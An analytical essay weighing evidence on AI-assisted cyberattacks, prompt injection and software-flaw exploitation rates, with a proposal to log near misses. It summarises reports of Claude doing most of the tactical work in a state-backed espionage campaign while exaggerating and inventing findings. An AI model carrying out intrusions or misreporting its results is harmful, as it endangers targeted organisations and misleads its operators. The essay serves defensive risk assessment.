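Another objection is that attacks may have done little harm because companies worked hard to stop them. If a bank has had no robberies since it installed a vault, that isn't a reason to remove the vault. If prompt injection does little harm because developers have trained their models to resist it, a developer that stopped this training could increase the harm.

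However, the accidents on record are also only those that existing protection failed to stop, because backups and code reviews prevent an unknown number of deletions. To find out what a defence contributes, a company could run two copies of an agent on invented data, one with the defence and one without, and attack both. A defence that passes this test is worth keeping, but spending more on it may not help.

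### Evidence that AI-assisted attacks are growing

Past harm is also a poor predictor of future harm if AI gives attackers abilities they didn't have before. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In September 2025, the company detected a campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

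Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale largely without human intervention. If so, no one could have used earlier records to estimate how often such attacks happen.

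In its September 2026 report, the company found that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill.

These reports show that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but not how common such attacks are. Anthropic sees only how its own models are used, and it writes that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it argues that defenders need Claude for the same abilities attackers misuse.

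Other organisations have reported increases. CrowdStrike counted nearly twice as many AI-enabled attacks as a year earlier, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and such a count can also rise because investigators get better at recognising the use of AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has less to gain from reporting an increase, has seen more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

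David Chismon and two colleagues add in the agency's post that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Past records may therefore still help predict which weaknesses attackers will exploit, even if they may be out of date on how often attackers will strike.

Most of this evidence concerns criminals and spies who use AI as a tool. A company needs to protect its computers against them whether or not it has any agents of its own. The evidence is much less useful for predicting whether outsiders will take control of the company's agent through prompt injection, so it is a weak reason to prioritize injection over accidents when testing that agent.

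### The share of software flaws that attackers exploit

Those who think the alarm has gone too far often point out that attackers use only a small share of known software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts that share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, concludes that AI's ability to find flaws has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". Garrity adds that the risk is real but has had a modest effect so far.

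The 1.4% is a ratio between two different sets of flaws. In that half-year, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws. It divided 495 by the number of flaws published in the same period, which must have been about 35,000. Many of the 495 had been public for months or years, and attackers may still exploit some of the newly published flaws.

The exploitation rate can change considerably depending on which flaws are counted. VulnCheck (2026) reported that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws from 2025. It added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, but fewer than half had 2025 identifiers. Dividing all 884 by the 48,150 flaws published in 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*) gives a rate of 1.8%.

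The exploitation rate can fall even while attackers exploit more flaws. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the rate fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later because publication grew faster than exploitation. Compared with the previous six months, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published flaws by 45%. If researchers use AI to find thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker wants, the rate will fall, but no company will be safer as a result.

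By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, more than twice the total for 2025. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share was still about 1.4%. If that share applies to all 100,222, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws, compared with 884 in all of 2025.

Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research unit, used the US government's narrower list of exploited flaws and also found that exploitation was growing more slowly than publication. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose by 105% in a year and additions to the list by 37%. Two of the researchers, Kri Dontje and Yves Younan, write that "disclosure does not equal weaponization". They are right that a doubling of known flaws doesn't mean a doubling of attacks, but 37% in one year is still a large increase.

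Few flaws are known to have been exploited, so a team that chose which to fix at random would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that no attacker is known to have used. Starting with flaws that attackers already exploit should prevent much more harm for the same effort.

The rate doesn't measure how much harm attackers do, because one exploited flaw in a widely used product can let them into thousands of companies. Verizon's breach data showed that attackers commonly get in through software flaws. The rate also doesn't compare attacks with accidents. The other 98.6% are flaws with no known exploitation, not harmless mistakes, and a storage folder that somebody left open would not normally appear in the list of flaws.

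### Testing a threat that has not arrived

Warnings about future attacks can become impossible to disprove. If people treat every quiet year as luck and every major attack as confirmation, no evidence could justify spending less on defense against attackers. People who expect AI to cause a wave of attacks can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect to see and when.

One such test could use Garrity's data. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as the comparable figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If AI helps attackers use new flaws sooner, this number should rise. It had not risen by June, although the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that it was exploited had fallen from 120 days to 80.

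Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was already measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The rise that the British agency describes began only after Garrity's data ended. If the same count for the second half of 2026 is still about 200, the case for a rapid change will be weaker.

Disasters that happen once a century need a different test, because we can learn little about them from a decade without one. Wheatley and colleagues recommend learning from near misses, as the nuclear industry does. In 2011, the same tsunami hit two nuclear plants in Fukushima. Daini happened to keep one external power line and avoided a complete blackout, but its neighbour Daiichi did not. Daini's operators would miss most of what they could learn about the danger if they studied only a list of accidents that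 left out their plant.

A company with AI agents could likewise record each deletion that only a backup reversed and each intrusion that only the last safeguard stopped. If it had 20 of these near misses a year, and engineers estimated that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly risk would be about 1%. The estimate would be rough, but others could check its parts, and the company could update it as it logged more events. The log would have to cover attacks and accidents equally well. Wheatley and colleagues found many reports of exposed data that nobody had exploited, but fewer reports of attacks that almost succeeded.
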